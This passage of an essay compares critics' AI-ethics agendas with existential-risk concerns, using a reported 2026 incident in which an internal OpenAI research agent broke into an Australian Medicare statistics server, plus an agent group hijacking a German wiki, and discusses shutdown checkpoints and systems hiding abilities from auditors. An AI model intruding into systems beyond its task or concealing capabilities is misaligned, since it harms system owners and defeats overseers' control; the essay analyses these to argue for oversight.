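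The agendas address the risk of concentrated power better than their reputation for ignoring the long term would suggest. Longtermists also fear that a dictator could use advanced AI to rule indefinitely. Existential-risk researchers count permanent tyranny as an existential catastrophe even if nobody dies, so tools that keep data and models in many hands reduce existential risk by their definition.

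### The agent in the Medicare portal

A real incident from 2026 is a better test of these tools than a hypothetical one. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government tabled in parliament.

OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get unpublished data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it turned to a Services Australia website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It found a way to run commands on the server without a password. It read parts of the program files, obtained a list of files and created a small test file.

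OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of billions of runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia at an address for tip-offs from the public. Staff there first saw the email almost 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office heard about the incident nine days after the email arrived.

*OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that investigators had found no evidence by 24 September that the agent reached personal information. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that three other government systems might have been compromised. The harm was minor as far as anyone knows, but this was a small-scale loss of control because the agent broke into a computer that nobody had asked it to break into.

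Narrow design would have prevented the breach, because a program that could only download published tables from a fixed list of sites would have stopped when it ran out of tables. The agent's task, to research medical spending, was reasonably well defined, but OpenAI did not specify the means it could use. Gebru's argument therefore needs an added requirement for agents, that developers define what a system may do as well as what it is for.

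An audit of the Medicare server might have found the flaw before the agent did, but it would not have protected other servers. Auditors who test products before release would have missed the agent because it was internal. Inspectors with access to OpenAI's records could have found the breach sooner if they had known where to look among billions of runs.

Liability did not prevent the breach, and afterwards it was unclear whether it applied. Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, asked for urgent advice on whether anyone had committed an offence. Hacking laws usually depend on what a person intended, and OpenAI had asked the agent for research. The critics' insistence on naming the people responsible is most useful here, because somebody at OpenAI decided to give internet access to an agent that lacked the usual safeguards. A law that held developers liable for what their agents do would cover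 that decision without a debate about what the machine intended.

The principle of consent explains what was wrong, because Services Australia had offered the public only its statistics, but a consent rule could not stop the agent. Refusal would have achieved even less, because the agent could still have reached the portal from outside if the Australian government had banned every OpenAI product from its offices.

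Rules for large models might have made OpenAI disclose the breach earlier. OpenAI told Services Australia 83 days after the breach happened and at least 29 days after its own staff had recorded it. California's law allows developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, so a report would have been due by 27 August if the 15 days began on 12 August. But a breach that hurt nobody may not qualify as critical, and a report to officials in California would not have warned anyone in Canberra. A useful rule would require the company to tell the computer's owner directly, through a contact monitored day and night.

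### Three popular arguments, examined

In 2025, Swoboda and other philosophers reconstructed three of the critics' arguments from newspapers, blogs and interviews, and concluded that none gives a compelling reason to neglect existential risk. None of the three arguments depends on highly capable systems being impossible.

According to the *Distraction Argument*, talk of extinction draws attention away from present harm by increasing hype and investment, letting executives dominate policy and companies steer the debate towards the future, and turning legislators towards hypothetical systems. Swoboda and colleagues found little support for any of these links. On whether companies steer the debate, for example, they note that Google's chief executive called biased output from the company's image generator "unacceptable" and took the feature offline.

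Survey experiments also failed to find that extinction warnings reduce people's concern about present harms. The critics' best reply is about laws rather than opinions. Swoboda and colleagues cited President Biden's executive order on AI as evidence that politicians still cared about present harms, but Trump revoked it in January 2025, the month their paper appeared. Since then, duties to prevent discrimination have fared worse than duties on the largest models in both America and Europe. That pattern fits the critics' argument, although hostility to anti-discrimination law is enough to explain much of it in America.

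The *Argument from Human Frailty* starts from the claim that AI threatens humanity only when people are careless, greedy, badly informed or malicious. If so, reducing those failings reduces the risk, and people already have good reasons to reduce them. The conclusion is that people need not devote much to superintelligence scenarios.

Swoboda and colleagues object that society could both study the scenarios and address human failings, and that studying the scenarios may show which failings matter most. They add that several researchers could each act responsibly and still together produce something dangerous. A defender could call that a failing too, but then every accident would count as human frailty and the argument would not help anyone decide what to do. Swoboda and colleagues also doubt that people can overcome their limits in time. Leading experts disagree so widely about the risk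 that some of them must be badly wrong, and humanity may get only one chance with a superintelligent system.

Feminist critics can make a stronger version of this argument, because they mostly blame power and incentives rather than human nature. Laws can't prevent carelessness in general, but they can change who profits from a risky decision, who may veto it and who is liable when it goes wrong. The argument that there is only one chance is also less decisive than it looks, since people can learn from small failures such as the incidents of 2026. But they can learn only from failures that companies disclose, and they would learn nothing from failures that a system was able to hide.

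The *Checkpoints for Intervention Argument* lists moments when people could still prevent a disaster. They could decline to build a superintelligent system, keep control of its electricity and chips, avoid automating the whole economy, keep the system away from weapons, or switch it off. Steven Pinker's version is "don't build one". In 2016, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, asked whether people wouldn't notice a hostile machine and turn it off, though he has since become more worried.

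Swoboda and colleagues think every checkpoint after a superintelligent system exists is unreliable, because the system could earn money on financial markets, break into weapons facilities, persuade people to help it and copy itself to other computers. The Medicare breach supports them on the more basic question of whether people would notice. Schmidt assumed they would, but one of the best-funded AI companies took up to 54 days to record what its own agent had done.

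They find the earliest checkpoint more promising, but see two obstacles. Developers may not recognise that they are about to build something dangerous, because new abilities can appear unexpectedly. Competitors may also not agree to stop, just as no leading laboratory joined the pause proposed in 2023.

Gebru's position addresses the first obstacle quite well. A regulator who banned systems without a defined task would not have to predict when a model becomes dangerous, and could tell from a company's own description of its product whether the task is defined. The Native nations and Arizona councils that rejected data centres have also created checkpoints without anyone agreeing on what superintelligence is. Neither approach addresses the second obstacle, because a company barred from one county or country can still build in another. The critics have thought less about international agreement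 than supporters of a superintelligence ban have.

### What people who fear loss of control could use

The 2024 *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* finds "significant overlap" in what the two camps want from AI, although they have clashed over priorities. The incidents of 2026 suggest some practical places to start.

People who fear loss of control could limit permissions as Gebru limits tasks, giving an agent access only to the tools and sites its job requires. Computer security experts have long given similar advice about human users. The critics would add that the owners of those sites should have a say, which Services Australia did not get.

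They could also treat workers as sources of information, as the critics do. In 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents hijacked a German wiki, and the company confirmed it only after Reuters reported it. According to Fortune (2026), unnamed employees said that executives had pressed them to keep quiet, while OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone. Two years earlier, whistleblowers complained to the American financial regulator that OpenAI's agreements stopped staff from reporting safety concerns. Milagros Miceli and colleagues asked for limits on non-disclosure agreements so that data workers could describe their conditions. The same limits would let an engineer describe a runaway agent. California's whistleblower protection may not cover the wiki hijacking, because it was not a catastrophe.

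Another gap is in who tests the models. A workshop that Lazar helped to organise at Stanford's McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society noted that much work on AI safety leaves out community advocacy groups, though their exact role remains unsettled. Content moderators would be an obvious group to include in testing. They have spent years watching people get round the rules of online platforms, and could probably suggest kinds of misuse that a model's developers have missed. The Data Workers' Inquiry already has a procedure for paying such people, training them and protecting their identities.

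None of this would detect a system that hid its abilities from its auditors and its own developers. The critics' only real protection against such a system is Gebru's advice not to build it, which the leading companies are not following.
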